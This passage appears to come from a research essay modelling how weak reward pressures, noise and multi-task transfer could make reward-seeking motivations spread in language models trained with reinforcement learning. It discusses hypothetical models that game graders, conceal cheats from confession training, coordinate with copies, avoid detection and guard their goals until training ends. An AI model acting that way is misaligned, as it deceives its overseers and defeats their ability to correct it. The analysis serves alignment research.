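*Reinforce-Ada* (2025) criticizes filtering by dynamic sampling because it concentrates training on a narrow band of medium-difficulty questions, usually discarding both the very easy and the very hard. On hard questions, *Learning from Hard Prompts* (2026) finds that this filtering mostly strengthens the push against the sampled wrong answers and does little to strengthen the push towards the rare right one. A habit that helps the model find a rare solution might therefore be reinforced less by hard questions than their number in the batch suggests. Even with filtering, the supply of questions need not run out quickly. In the calculations of *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*, the share of questions discarded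 rises as the model improves but levels off below 100%, because some questions continue to produce both right and wrong answers.

A mixture of easy and hard tasks can also renew the gap without intervention. In *On the Emergence of Implicit Curriculum in RLVR Learning Dynamics*, Huang, Wen and colleagues (2026) analysed a one-layer network that learns to carry out chains of operations and earns reward only for the final result. If the tasks include chains of many lengths, short ones still provide a signal while slightly longer ones become learnable, so the model is always partway through learning something. If the lengths are too far apart, progress stops for a long time and then resumes suddenly. In experiments with multiplication, a gradual range of digit lengths likewise gave steady progress, while a few widely spaced lengths led to long plateaus. In a run with a gradual range of difficulty,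 the share of tasks with mixed results could remain high for most of training, and the running total of the gap would continue to grow.

### What can still change the model once reward is flat?

Reward is only one influence on a model's weights. Training programs often shrink the weights slightly at each update (weight decay), and some add a bonus for varied output or a KL penalty that pulls the model back towards its earlier behaviour. Random sampling also moves the weights. Any of these could favour one motivation over another when both earn full reward.

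The best-known example is grokking. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) defines it as reaching near-perfect accuracy on test examples long after reaching it on training examples. Experimenters usually study it in small networks that learn modular addition, which means adding two numbers and keeping the remainder after division by a fixed number, such as 113. The network first memorizes the sums in its training set and fails on the rest. Much later, with no visible change in training accuracy, it switches to a general rule and gets the rest right.

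*Explaining grokking through circuit efficiency* (2023) attributes the switch to competition between two circuits, meaning parts of the network that each carry out one computation. One circuit memorizes the training examples and the other applies a general rule, and both give right answers on the training set. Weight decay favours whichever can produce confident answers with smaller weights. The memorizing circuit needs larger weights with every additional example, while the general circuit needs weights of about the same size for any number of examples. Weight decay therefore favours the general circuit on a large dataset and the memorizing circuit on a small one.

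If that is right, the pressure should change direction when the dataset shrinks, and it does. The experimenters trained networks on the full set of sums until they answered everything correctly, then continued for 100,000 steps on a smaller part of the same data. With around 800 to 1,000 examples left, accuracy on the sums left out fell to about 70%. Networks that started from scratch needed about 2,000 examples to reach the same accuracy. So even after 100,000 steps, a network's final accuracy depended on its history as well as on the pressure. The critical dataset size varies between experiments, and *Omnigrok* (2022) puts it at about a quarter of all possible sums, or roughly 3,200 of the 12,769 in addition modulo 113.

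Grokking is the clearest demonstration that a weak, steady preference can decide between two solutions with equal training accuracy. It can also take a very long time. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability* (2023), networks with less weight decay took much longer to switch, and those with no weight decay or similar constraint never did. *Omnigrok* predicts that the waiting time is inversely proportional to the weight decay, although networks with very little of it switched sooner than predicted. *Grokking as Structural Inference* (2026) derives a minimum length for the plateau:

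plateau ≥ (2/λ) × ln(size of the weights after memorizing ÷ largest size at which the rule can take over)

Here λ is the strength of the weight decay, so a tenth of the decay means at least ten times the wait.

When language models are trained with reinforcement learning, weight decay is often so weak that this mechanism would barely have started. For reinforcement learning on their smaller model, Cheng and colleagues used a learning rate of at most one millionth and a weight decay of 0.01. The usual implementation multiplies the two, so each update shrinks the weights by at most one part in a hundred million. Halving the weights this way would take at least 69 million updates.

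Weight decay may not fully explain grokking. *What Can Grokking Teach Us About Learning Under Nonstationarity?* (2025) notes that the causal role of weight size remains unclear. *Noise-Driven Escape from Metastable Phases explains Grokking in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) proposes that a network stays in a poor solution until random variation in its updates carries it over a barrier. The logarithm of the waiting time is then proportional to the batch size divided by the learning rate. If the escape takes 1,000 steps at one batch size, it would take about a million at twice that size with the same learning rate. Large batches could therefore keep a model in its current solution for an entire practical run.

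Noise can also move a network gradually, with no barrier to cross. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (2021) studies networks that have many equally good solutions connected to each other, like points on the floor of a valley. With learning rate η, the network takes on the order of 1/η steps to reach the floor, then on the order of 1/η² steps to drift a noticeable distance along it. For η = 0.001, that is roughly a thousand steps and then a million. Someone who stopped testing when performance levelled off would miss nearly all of the drift.

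A third effect occurs even without noise. A classifier trained with the standard logistic loss never reaches zero loss, because it can always become more confident. In the simplest case, the confidence w grows at the rate e^(−w), which gives w = ln(1 + t) after training time t. It is 9.2 after 10,000 units of time and 13.8 after a million, so a hundred times more training increases it by only half. In 2018, Soudry and colleagues proved that on separable data this slow growth turns a linear classifier towards the boundary with the widest margin, which is as far as possible from the nearest examples of both classes. Training therefore still favours some classifiers over others when all have perfect accuracy, but this preference acts at logarithmic speed.

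These results all come from supervised training and apply only partly to GRPO. A supervised example still produces a small gradient when the model gets it right, but a GRPO group in which every answer is correct produces no gradient from the reward. Drift then depends on occasional failures or on other terms in the training objective.

### Tests in reinforcement learning

Wang, Yang and colleagues (2025) came closest to testing this directly in *Reinforcement Learning for Reasoning in Large Language Models with One Training Example*. They trained Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on a single question, with 1,024 attempts and eight updates per step. Accuracy on that question levelled off near 100% before step 100. The average score on six mathematics benchmarks then rose another 3.4 points by step 1,540, after roughly 12,000 updates. With a different training question, the benchmark average rose 9.9 points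 between steps 500 and 2,000.

This resembles grokking, but weight decay did not cause it. On one benchmark, the model scored 71.8% when the training formula contained only the reward-driven term and 71.4% with weight decay added. Most of the late improvement depended on a bonus for varied output. Without that bonus, Wang and colleagues saw little gain after step 150, about when accuracy on the training question levelled off. The bonus alone, with no reward for right answers, raised the benchmark score from 36.0% to 63.4%, which means that much of the total improvement could have happened without selection by reward.

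The model also used "rethink", "recheck" and "recalculate" more often in its benchmark answers after the reward had levelled off, especially after about step 1,250. By step 1,860, its answers to the training question mixed a correct calculation with unreadable text in several languages, and the grader still accepted them. Once different ways of answering earned the same reward, the model's behaviour kept changing in ways that nobody had selected for. A run with 1,209 questions showed nothing similar. Its training accuracy had not levelled off after 2,000 steps, and the same words became slightly less common.

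*RL Grokking Recipe* (2025) uses "grokking" for a different plateau, in which models earned very little reward on programming tasks for a long time, then improved abruptly. That plateau comes before the model has found a solution, so it provides no evidence about motivations that already earn full reward.

Chen and colleagues' 20-pass run is better evidence of what late updates do on ordinary training sets. Between the fifth and twentieth passes, the model's chance of solving a problem from two hard test sets in one attempt rose only from 37.3% to 37.7%, while its chance of solving one at least once in 256 attempts fell from 75.2% to 70.6%. Chen and colleagues explain that training strengthens the most common correct solutions most often because the model samples them most often, so the less common ones become less likely even though they are no worse.

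The softmax bandit from the previous section shows how this happens. Take two correct approaches with probabilities a and b, and let f be the overall failure rate. Under the plain policy gradient, each update changes the log of their ratio by h × f × (a − b). If one approach appears in 60% of rollouts, the other in 1%, and the remaining 39% fail, the change is 0.23 per update in favour of the common approach, with h = 1. A reward advantage of 0.01 for the rare approach would add less than 0.01 in the other direction. The effect continues until there are no more failures. In a model that behaves like this bandit, a rare grader-checking habit could become rarer relative to a common approach throughout the period when it earns slightly more reward.

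## Can noise or rarity stop the build-up?

Under the two growth laws, every update moves the habit by exactly its average amount. Real updates scatter around that average because the model learns from a limited sample of rollouts. Rarity is a separate obstacle, since a pattern that never appears in a rollout can't earn reward.

### Steady drift against random movement

Suppose each update changes the habit's log-odds by a fixed drift μ plus a random amount with mean zero and standard deviation σ. After T updates the drift adds up to μT. The random amounts partly cancel. If they are independent, their variances add, giving a total variance of σ²T and a standard deviation of σ√T. Drift and noise are therefore equal when

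μT = σ√T, which gives T = (σ/μ)²

With a drift of 0.01 and noise of 0.5 per update:

| Updates | Total drift | Typical random movement | Chance that the habit has become more common |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 1 | 5 | 58% |
| 2,500 | 25 | 25 | 84% |
| 10,000 | 100 | 50 | 98% |
| 40,000 | 400 | 100 | over 99.99% |

Noise of this kind delays the build-up but can't prevent it. Halving the reward gap doubles the takeover time when there is no noise, but quadruples the time that drift needs to overtake noise.

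A movement of 25 in log-odds during that delay is enough to take a habit from 0.1% of rollouts to nearly all of them, or to practically none. A habit that starts at 0.1% with no reward advantage still has a 39% chance of appearing in most rollouts after 2,500 updates. The drift of 0.01 raises that chance to 77%. So at this level of noise, finding that a habit has taken over is poor evidence that it had a reward advantage.

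The noise in the coding example can be estimated from the batch itself. With N rollouts per update, propensity p, reward gap d and a standard deviation s in the reward, drift overtakes noise after about

T = (s/d)² ÷ (N·p(1 − p)) updates

Here s is 0.4 and d is 0.01, so (s/d)² is 1,600. For a rare habit, N·p·T is roughly the number of rollouts that have shown it so far, which means that drift wins once about 1,600 rollouts have shown the habit. A tester would need about the same number to measure the habit's average reward to within 0.01. With DeepSeek's 512 rollouts per update, this takes 66 updates if the habit appears in 5% of rollouts and about 3,100 if it appears in 0.1%. (Under the replicator law with h = 1, the noise in the second case is 0.56 per update, so the values in the table are close to what the example implies.)

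The step size h drops out of this formula because a bigger step magnifies drift and noise equally. But h determines how far noise moves the habit's log-odds before drift dominates. For the habit at 0.1%, that distance is about 31 when h = 1 and 0.3 when h = 0.01. With large steps, chance may determine the outcome before selection has much effect, much as Lattimore's learner settles at random on one of two good actions.

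Under the plain-gradient law, a rare habit hardly moves in either direction, because the factor p(1 − p) shrinks the noise along with the drift. Chance then mostly affects when the habit takes over. A habit that starts at 0.1% is expected to take over after 101,000 updates, and chance shifts that by roughly 12,000 either way. This agrees with the theorems for noisy bandits. *Rethinking the Global Convergence of Softmax Policy Gradient with Linear Function Approximation* also shows that the average shortfall eventually shrinks in proportion to ln(T)/T.

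The square-root rule depends on the random amounts being independent, and they aren't if a company trains repeatedly on the same small set of problems. Suppose a habit has no effect on average across all possible problems, but its effect varies from problem to problem with a standard deviation of 0.1. On a set of 100 problems, its average effect will typically be about 0.01 in either direction, by chance. Every pass through the set repeats the same effect, so it accumulates like real drift.

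### When something pulls the habit back

Noise becomes a permanent obstacle if some other force keeps returning the habit to a fixed level. A KL penalty exerts a pull like this, and so might other training that keeps reasserting the model's old behaviour. Let the pull remove a fraction k of the habit's distance from its reference level z₀ at each update:

change in z = μ − k(z − z₀) + noise

The pull toward z₀ gets stronger as the habit moves away from it, until pull and drift cancel. With μ = 0.01 and k = 0.001, they cancel at a distance of μ/k = 10. The spread caused by noise also stops growing, because the pull gradually erases each random movement. It settles at about σ/√(2k), which is 11 when σ = 0.5. The habit gets most of the way to this balance within a few thousand updates, and after that a million more make no difference on average.

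If the reference level is the starting propensity of 0.1%, the balance point is a log-odds of about +3, at which the habit appears in 96% of rollouts. But because the spread is larger than the average shift, the habit would appear in fewer than half of rollouts in about 39% of such runs, however long they lasted. Weakening the pull increases the average shift more than the spread. With a pull of 0.0001, the average shift would be 100 and the spread about 35.

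### How noisy are real updates?

The usual measure of this noise comes from supervised learning and game-playing agents. McCandlish, Kaplan and Amodei (2018), in *An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training*, defined the gradient noise scale. The gradient is the direction in which a small change to the weights would improve the model fastest, and each training example gives a different estimate of it. In its simple form:

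noise scale = total variance of the single-example gradients ÷ squared length of the average gradient

Averaging over a batch of B examples divides the gradient's variance by B, so the noise scale is the batch size at which signal and noise in one update are about equal. Doubling the batch roughly halves the number of updates needed when the batch is well below the noise scale, but the extra examples are mostly wasted when it is well above. McCandlish and colleagues explain that the noise in many small-batch updates averages out, so together they move the model in the right direction using nearly the same total number of examples as fewer large-batch updates.

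"An Empirical Model of Large-Batch Training" reports a noise scale of at least 10 million observations for agents playing Dota 2 with five players on each side. It also reports that the noise scale usually rises during training, because the average gradient shrinks as the model improves while the noise stays about the same. For a weak habit, this adds to the problem of a closing gap, since the signal falls but the random movement may not.

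The measure gives only an order-of-magnitude estimate. *OpenGNS* (Aach, Wang and colleagues, 2026) reports it for 433 training runs on images and text, none of which used reinforcement learning. Changing the learning rate alone altered it by nearly a factor of ten. It tended to overestimate the largest efficient batch size for classifiers and underestimate it for generative models.

In *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on mathematics, with batches of 512 to 32,768 responses, and recorded the length of the gradient. If a gradient is almost all noise, its length should fall as one over the square root of the batch size, an exponent of −0.5. The measured exponent was −0.468 between 512 and 8,192 responses. The decline slowed at the top of the range, where doubling the batch from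 16,384 to 32,768 reduced the length to 82% of its previous value, compared with the 71% expected from pure noise.

These figures allow a rough estimate of the noise, though gradient length measures it only indirectly. If the squared length is the squared signal plus a noise term proportional to 1/B, the last doubling implies a noise scale of about 30,000 responses. With that noise scale, the exponent over the smaller batches would be −0.46, close to what Li and colleagues measured.

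*To Critic Or Not To Critic* (Wei, Pu and colleagues, 2026) gives a formula for how noise affects a single update. If the gradient estimate has no systematic error, its expected cosine similarity to the true gradient is about 1/√(1 + noise scale/B), where B is the batch size. A similarity of 1 means the same direction, and 0 means perpendicular. With a noise scale of 30,000, the similarity is 0.13 for a batch of 512 and 0.46 for 8,192. Common optimizers also keep the size of each step roughly constant whatever the length of the gradient, so most of a small-batch step goes in random directions and only a small part is drift. Noise therefore slows the build-up as well as adding randomness to it.

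The slowdown doesn't waste the rollouts. When Li and colleagues raised the learning rate with the square root of the batch size, one run reached 77% accuracy after 120 updates of 1,024 rollouts, and another reached it after 15 updates of 8,192. Both used about 123,000 rollouts. Larger batches were less efficient, and the two largest needed 60% more rollouts. Within the efficient range, the number of rollouts is a better measure of how much selection a run has applied than the number of updates.

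Other results suggest that reinforcement learning is unusually noisy. Fan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Muon Beyond Pretraining*, compared GRPO with supervised fine-tuning on the same small model and found a much lower signal-to-noise ratio throughout the GRPO run. They attribute this to the use of a single reward for a whole response, and to features of GRPO that reweight or cut off parts of the gradient. Muon, an optimizer that makes the strong and weak directions in an update almost equal in size, drove the model's accuracy to nearly zero, while the standard AdamW optimizer improved it steadily.

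*GradAlign* (2026), which proposes a method for choosing training problems, measured how closely each problem's gradient matched the gradient on a validation set, then repeated the measurement with new samples. The correlation between the two sets of scores was only 0.30 with 32 responses per problem, 0.49 with 128, and 0.79 with 512. Even the direction in which one problem pushes a model is therefore hard to estimate from a few dozen responses.

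Longer tasks probably make the training signal noisier, because one reward covers more decisions. In a simulated running task, Wei and colleagues found that the noise scale rose from 144 to 4,032 as they lengthened episodes from 5 actions to 200. They measured this effect only in simple control tasks, so its size in language-model agents is unknown.

All these figures describe the update as a whole, and the change in a single habit can be much noisier. In the coding example, one update would need about 34,000 rollouts for drift to equal noise if the habit appears in 5% of them, and 1.6 million if it appears in 0.1%. No batch in the experiments above comes near the second figure, so drift towards a rare, weakly favoured habit can exceed the noise only by accumulating over many updates.

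*Linear Dynamics in the RLVR Training of Large Language Models* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) provides direct evidence that noisy updates accumulate. The researchers fitted straight lines to the path of each weight during reinforcement learning and to the log-probabilities of individual tokens. Words such as "wait" and "but" became steadily more likely. Across 13 combinations of model, data and method, the lines typically explained more than 70% of the variation. For supervised fine-tuning the figure was 43%, and adding artificial noise to the training signal raised it to as much as 58%.

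A high score on this test is weaker evidence of drift than it looks. Charles Nelson and Heejoon Kang showed in 1984 that, on average, a straight line explains about 44% of the variation in a random walk with no drift. The scores above 70% are much higher than that, so some real drift is likely. Wang and colleagues could also predict later models by extending the line, which wouldn't work for a random walk without drift. Extending it from the first 300 steps worked best at around step 900, and going further made performance worse.

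A habit that drifts steadily need not be rare. Wang and colleagues argue that noisy rewards make infrequent patterns very hard to learn, so the updates mostly strengthen patterns that are already common in successful answers. If so, noise filters out rare habits, the kind whose build-up is in question, at least until they become common.

### The comparison with population genetics

For about a century, biologists have studied when chance outweighs weak selection. In a finite population, a gene variant's frequency changes at random from one generation to the next because some individuals happen to leave more offspring. Biologists call this random change "drift". According to Motoo Kimura's work, selection outweighs drift only if the variant's advantage is well above 1/(2N), where N is the effective size of the population. With N = 10,000, an advantage much smaller than 0.005% makes almost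 no difference to whether the variant spreads or disappears.

Even a variant that clears this threshold easily will usually die out by chance while it has few carriers. By Kimura's formula, a new mutation with a 1% advantage has only about a 2% chance of spreading through the whole population, though that's 400 times the chance of a mutation with no advantage.

Michael Lynch's drift-barrier hypothesis applies the same reasoning to traits that improve by small steps. As a trait nears perfection, each further improvement is worth less, until the benefit is too small for selection to act on. Lynch used this to explain why species with small populations tend to have higher mutation rates, since selection stops improving the accuracy of their DNA copying sooner.

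In training, the batch plays something like the role of the population, because the variance of the random changes is inversely proportional to batch size. A habit whose reward gap shrinks as the model improves also resembles a trait approaching Lynch's barrier. But the biological barrier depends on a steady supply of harmful mutations that undo past improvements, and training has a counterpart only if something pulls the habit back. Without that pull, a smaller constant reward gap slows the build-up but doesn't stop it.

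A more serious problem with the comparison is that training directly edits one set of weights, whereas natural selection acts on a population whose members reproduce. A gene variant that falls to zero copies is gone until the same mutation happens again, but a habit that falls to one rollout in a billion still has a nonzero probability, which updates to quite different behaviour can raise through shared weights. Developers also choose the batch size and learning rate, so they partly control how much chance matters. For these reasons, Kimura's threshold can't be applied numerically to a training run.

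### Patterns that training never samples

Suppose a pattern appears in one rollout in ten million. The probability that a run of a million rollouts contains it at least once is

1 − (1 − 0.0000001)^1,000,000 ≈ 9.5%

In the other nine runs out of ten, the pattern receives no direct reinforcement, whatever reward it would have earned. A run of DeepSeek's length, with 5.3 million rollouts, has about a 41% chance of producing the pattern at least once. A 95% chance requires about 30 million rollouts.

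One appearance is not enough for a weakly rewarded pattern either. If the pass rate is 81% with the grader-checking habit and 80% without it, a single attempt gives almost no evidence of whether the habit helps. If drift needs about 1,600 appearances to overtake noise, a pattern that stayed at one in ten million would need 16 billion rollouts. By the same calculation, in 5.3 million rollouts, reward can reliably favour the habit only if it starts in at least 0.03% of them. A trick that raised the pass rate from 80% to 100% would need only about four appearances, so rarity protects against weak advantages far better than against strong ones.

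Turner's 2022 essay *Reward is not the optimization target* applies this limit to motivations. Reward strengthens the computations that led to the rewarded action, so what a model already does determines what can be reinforced. Training can create new abilities, but it does so through small changes to weights that were active at the time. If the model solved a maze using computations about walls and exits, the update will refine those computations. There is no particular reason to expect it to create a representation of where the computer stores the reward.

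In the discussion that followed, Turner took the point further, arguing that the best-rewarded behaviour may have no effect on training at all. Turner's example was an agent that has learned to collect raspberries, each worth a reward of 1, and is then put in a maze with a blueberry worth 100. If the agent explores only by following its own inclinations, it may never reach the blueberry, and then the large reward changes nothing. An agent that understood its own training might even avoid the blueberry on purpose, to keep itself from coming to want blueberries.

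A critic in the same discussion replied that an agent able to predict how the blueberry would affect its training could also predict the reward, and would normally seek it. Turner answered that people noticed how vices reinforce themselves long before they knew about the brain's reward circuitry, so an agent could likewise learn to avoid the blueberry. Another participant, trying to explain Turner's view, suggested that the agent might predict the effects of its actions but still choose based on values it had learned earlier, which need not match the reward. A second critic argued that reward-seeking needs no special exploration. Because graders are imperfect, a model that chooses whatever it expects to be rewarded will sometimes outscore one that tries to do the job, and gradient descent tends to find what scores better.

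Much of the disagreement is about the starting probability. Turner's argument is strongest for an agent that begins with no concept of reward. A language model learns about graders, unit tests and reinforcement learning during pretraining, so it has these concepts before reinforcement learning starts. A thought like "what will the tests check?" is therefore unlikely to be a one-in-ten-million event. But a model can have a concept without being guided by it, so Turner's point still applies to a more elaborate motivation that the model has learned about but never acts on.

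Reinforcing one pattern can also make a related, unsampled pattern likely enough to appear. For example, checking what the user's tests cover is useful and common, and it probably shares weights with wondering what a hidden grader will reward. If training on the first habit raised the log-odds of the second by just 0.001 per update, then about 9,200 updates would make the second 10,000 times as likely, taking it from one rollout in ten million to one in a thousand. Training on the first habit could equally well make the second less likely. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* predicts that pretraining will have less influence as developers apply more reinforcement learning, which suggests that a starting probability near zero offers less protection in a long run than in a short one.

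### When two motivations earn almost the same reward

Some motivations, such as two versions of reward-seeking, are common enough to be sampled but lead to almost the same reward. An on-episode reward-seeker wants to maximize reward in its current rollout. A beyond-episode reward-seeker wants reward for a larger self, such as every copy of the model that shares its weights. The difference matters for safety because a beyond-episode reward-seeker has a reason to cooperate with other copies, avoid detection and plan for the long term.

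In most current training, the two kinds of model would behave alike. Each rollout has its own task and score, and nothing the model does in one affects the reward in another, so both kinds do best by scoring as well as they can on the current task. A 2026 essay on this choice concludes that selection against the beyond-episode version may be weak or absent under these conditions, so that version could survive training without trying to hide.

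A gap appears when episodes interact:

- **Confessions.** Some developers train a model to report honestly, in a separate episode, on what it did in an earlier one. A beyond-episode reward-seeker might conceal a successful cheat so that other copies can go on using it, and would lose reward for the false report.
- **Shared projects.** If several copies work on one codebase and each earns reward for its own part, time spent helping the others costs reward.
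- **Tampering.** Trying to make later tasks easier or later graders more lenient uses up effort, and a monitor may catch it.

Reasoning about later episodes also takes time that the model could spend on the task. Each of these pressures favours the on-episode version. But a capable beyond-episode reward-seeker might notice that acting on its wider goal would lead training to change that goal. It could then behave exactly like an on-episode reward-seeker until training ends, which the essay calls goal-guarding. This would shrink the gap back towards zero.

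If the two versions differ by 0.0001 in average reward and each guides half of the rollouts, drift needs about 64 million rollouts to overtake noise, 12 times as many as DeepSeek used. Over any shorter run, the outcome depends mainly on starting tendencies and luck. Pretraining text usually describes an AI system as one individual with one name, and companies train their models to have a stable character across conversations. Both may give a model a broad idea of itself before reward-seeking develops. But the two versions differ in little besides the scope of "self", so a small change to the weights might turn one into the other. By luck, two runs with the same recipe could therefore produce models with different motivations.

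For models deployed in the near future, the essay gives a 55% credence to on-episode reward-seekers, 25% to beyond-episode reward-seekers that guard their goals and 20% to those that don't. These credences compare the three types with each other and don't estimate how likely reward-seeking is. The on-episode type gets the most partly because, according to the essay, near-future training will probably involve some interaction between episodes and such models probably won't be good at goal-guarding. The other 45% still goes to motivations that reward does not favour, which is sensible when the pressure between the candidates is this weak.

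Developers could try to tell the two apart directly. *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations* describes "honest tests", in which developers credibly offer a model high reward for doing something harmful or unproductive. An on-episode reward-seeker should accept, even if it knows that the developers will then try to remove the tendency. A model that cares about reward in later episodes has a reason to refuse, and so does a model that doesn't want to do harm. A refusal therefore wouldn't settle the more worrying question of which of these two kinds of model it came from.

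## Can small pressures from many different tasks add up to one motivation?

Companies usually train a model on more than one kind of task. *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), a paper about an open model from the chip company NVIDIA, describes reinforcement learning in 21 environments at once, including mathematics, coding, safety, puzzles and several kinds of agentic work. Each environment is a set of similar tasks with a way of grading them.

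Suppose the coding model trains on a mixture like this and learns both to handle empty input files, which only one test suite checks, and to consider what the grader will check. Training reinforces the first habit only when that test suite comes up, but it can reinforce the second a little in every environment. If those gains carry over from one environment to another, they add up.

The number of different tasks may therefore matter more than the length of the run. Training longer on one task mostly gives the model time to master it, after which thinking about the grader no longer helps. With many tasks, the model has to master each one separately, and until it does, the same general habit of thinking about the grader can earn it reward on all of them.

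### A model with two ways to earn reward

*Physics of RL* turns this idea into a small mathematical model. It sorts rollouts into those that contain reward-seeking reasoning and those that don't, and follows three quantities on each task. The first is the propensity p of reward-seeking. The second is the average reward of reward-seeking rollouts, S, which the essay calls the reward-seeking skill. The third is the average reward of all other rollouts, L, or the local skill, which comes from heuristics suited to that task. The model's expected reward is a mixture:

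average reward = p·S + (1 − p)·L

All three quantities lie between 0 and 1, and training adjusts the log-odds of each. Under the plain policy gradient, each update has these effects:

- the log-odds of p rise by h·p(1 − p)·(S − L)
- the log-odds of S rise by a·p·S(1 − S)
- the log-odds of L rise by b·(1 − p)·L(1 − L)

The first line is the plain-gradient law with S − L as the reward gap. The other two lines let that gap change as the model improves at each way of working. It improves in proportion to how often it uses that way, so a kind of reasoning that appears in one rollout in a thousand gets a thousandth of the practice. Both skills can reach a perfect score. The step sizes h, a and b are the "learnabilities" of the three quantities.

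With several tasks, each task has its own p, S and L. An update on one task also moves the log-odds on the others by a fraction of the same change, called the transfer. If m tasks are alike and the transfer between any two is c, a quantity changes 1 + (m − 1)·c times as fast as it would with one task. The value of c can differ for the habit and for each of the two skills, and most of the model's conclusions depend on those differences.

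### What happens with one task

On a single task, reward-seeking can become dominant in two ways. It can start with a higher reward and spread before the local skill catches up, or it can start with an equal reward and improve faster. The second way is hard when reward-seeking is rare. If it appears in 0.1% of rollouts, its skill must be about a thousand times as learnable as the local one to improve at the same rate.

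The coding example shows how the first way can fail. Let S start at 0.81, L at 0.80 and p at 0.1%, with h = 1 and both skills learning at a rate of 0.001. The local skill reaches 0.81 after about 400 updates. By then the reward gaps have added up to 2, which raises the habit only from 0.1% to 0.1002%. The local skill keeps improving, but the reward-seeking skill stays near 0.81 because it gets almost no practice, so the gap turns negative. After 10,000 updates, the local skill is at 0.92 and the habit has fallen to 0.06%, and it keeps falling with further training.

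### What changes with many tasks

Suppose the model trains on m tasks like this one, each with its own local skills. Suppose also that the habit of asking about the grader transfers completely between tasks, that neither local skill transfers, and that every update includes a full batch from every task. The habit's log-odds then get m contributions per update, but each local skill still takes about 400 updates to catch up.

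With 100 tasks, the habit peaks at 0.125% before it declines, and with 400 tasks it peaks at 0.5%. With 1,000 tasks, it passes 50% after about 120 updates, while asking about the grader still pays. From then on the model practises reward-seeking more than its local skills, so the gap widens and the habit takes over for good. The dividing line is at about 500 tasks. For a rare habit, it is roughly

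critical number of tasks ≈ 1 / (starting propensity × running total of the gap from one task)

| Starting propensity | Tasks needed if only the habit transfers | Tasks needed if reward-seeking skill transfers too |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 9 | 5 |
| 1% | 48 | 23 |
| 0.1% | 500 | 230 |
| 0.01% | 5,000 | 2,300 |

Making the habit ten times rarer raises the critical number of environments about tenfold, so the relationship is a straight line on a log-log plot. *Physics of RL* reports a nearly straight line and calls it a scaling law for the emergence of reward-seeking. In the worked example, 21 environments would be enough only if the habit started in about 2% of rollouts, or 1% if the reward-seeking skill also transferred.

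Because real batches have a limited size, a batch that has to cover 1,000 tasks gives each task a thousandth of the practice. The habit then needs about 120,000 updates to reach half of rollouts, compared with 101,000 if the gap never closed. Breadth slows down the local skills that would otherwise have removed the habit's advantage, but it doesn't speed up the habit itself.

The straight line also depends on the growth law. If the habit followed the replicator law instead, and the skills were still learned as before, three tasks would be enough for a habit that starts at 0.1% and four for one that starts at 0.01%. The critical number of tasks from the toy model therefore can't be applied to a real optimizer.

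Transfer between local skills matters even more. In the example, the habit has to gain about 500 times as much from the whole set of tasks as each local skill does. If practice on one task improves the local skill for every other task by at least 0.2% as much as it improves the skill for that task, the ratio can't reach 500 however many tasks the company adds. Programming skill surely transfers between coding tasks far better than that. For a habit that starts at 5%, the limit on transfer is 12% instead of 0.2%. The case for breadth is therefore strongest when the tasks have little in common except that they are graded.

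*Physics of RL* also simulates tasks that differ from one another. Each task is a point in an abstract space, transfer between tasks weakens with distance, and learnabilities and starting values vary at random. Reward-seeking still became more common as tasks were added, provided that it helped on average and transferred no worse than the direct skills. The runs included up to 10,000 tasks and three ways of arranging the points, and the trend had a similar slope in all three. The absolute numbers of tasks mean little, because the simulations rescaled the distances in each arrangement to make the results comparable.

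### Costs, and skills that depend on each other

The essay describes its assumptions as strong and unrealistic. It treats every rollout as either reward-seeking or not, represents reward-seeking on each task by a single number, and adds up the transfers between tasks. It also assumes that all tasks run in parallel, though it reports that a curriculum of increasingly difficult tasks seems to lead to similar conclusions. The equations leave out sampling noise.

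The most doubtful assumption is that the two skills are independent. An AI that considers what the tests cover still has to write the program, so anything it learns about programming should help it either way. According to a footnote in the essay, a better model would let the local skill raise the reward-seeking skill, which would probably make reward-seeking more likely.

Suppose, as before, that asking about the grader always prevents one failure in twenty. The gap then shrinks slowly and never turns negative, and its running total reaches 62 after 10,000 updates instead of peaking at 2. If each update used a full batch from each of 16 tasks, a habit that starts at 0.1% of rollouts would reach half of them after slightly more than 10,000 updates. With independent skills, reaching half took about 500 tasks.

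One commenter objected that the essay's model doesn't account for the effort of extra reasoning or of acquiring a skill, and noted that including it could favor reward-seeking or work against it. If reward-seeking generalizes well and local skills don't, one general skill is easier to acquire than hundreds of separate ones, so training should converge on it even from a very low start. But if reward-seeking is "parasitic on local skill", the AI would do better to improve the local skill and skip the extra reasoning. The essay explicitly sets aside the penalties for long reasoning that some companies use.

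In the version with 16 tasks, a loss of just 0.005 reward per rollout would turn the gap negative once the model passed 90% of its tests without asking. The company would then need more than 70 tasks for the habit to take over. If the loss exceeded the benefit from the start, adding tasks would only weaken the habit faster, because each added task would add to the pressure against it.

The same commenter pointed out that arithmetic probably generalizes across environments too, and it isn't reward-seeking. Reading the instructions carefully and checking one's own work are also useful almost everywhere. The toy model shows how training on many tasks can favour a general pattern over local ones, but it includes only one general pattern. Predicting reward-seeking in particular also requires showing that training would favour it over these more benign general patterns.

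### A patchwork of narrow motivations

A patchwork of narrow motivations could score just as well as one general motivation. Mallen and Shlegeris call this an "optimal kludge" in *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*. One motivation might be to pass test cases, active only in coding tasks, and another might be to get high scores from a particular reward model, active only in chat. Developers may use only a handful of kinds of reward function, so one motivation for each could be enough. Narrow heuristics may also be faster, since the model can apply them without first working out what its grader rewards.

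They doubt that training will produce a very fragmented patchwork, mainly because such a patchwork performs badly in new situations. When a model has no suitable heuristic for an environment but can work out what would earn reward, the update strengthens whatever made it work that out. They compare this with pretraining, where a language model could in principle memorize each text, but general patterns receive more of the total update because they help with many texts.

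This reply needs a steady supply of environments that the patchwork doesn't already handle. A thousand new programming problems with the same kind of hidden tests add little, because the "pass the tests" motivation already covers them. A new kind of grader gives the general motivation an advantage, but only until the model learns a heuristic for that grader. Once the patchwork earns full reward everywhere, the general motivation has no advantage left, and whichever of the two is more common tends to become even more common.

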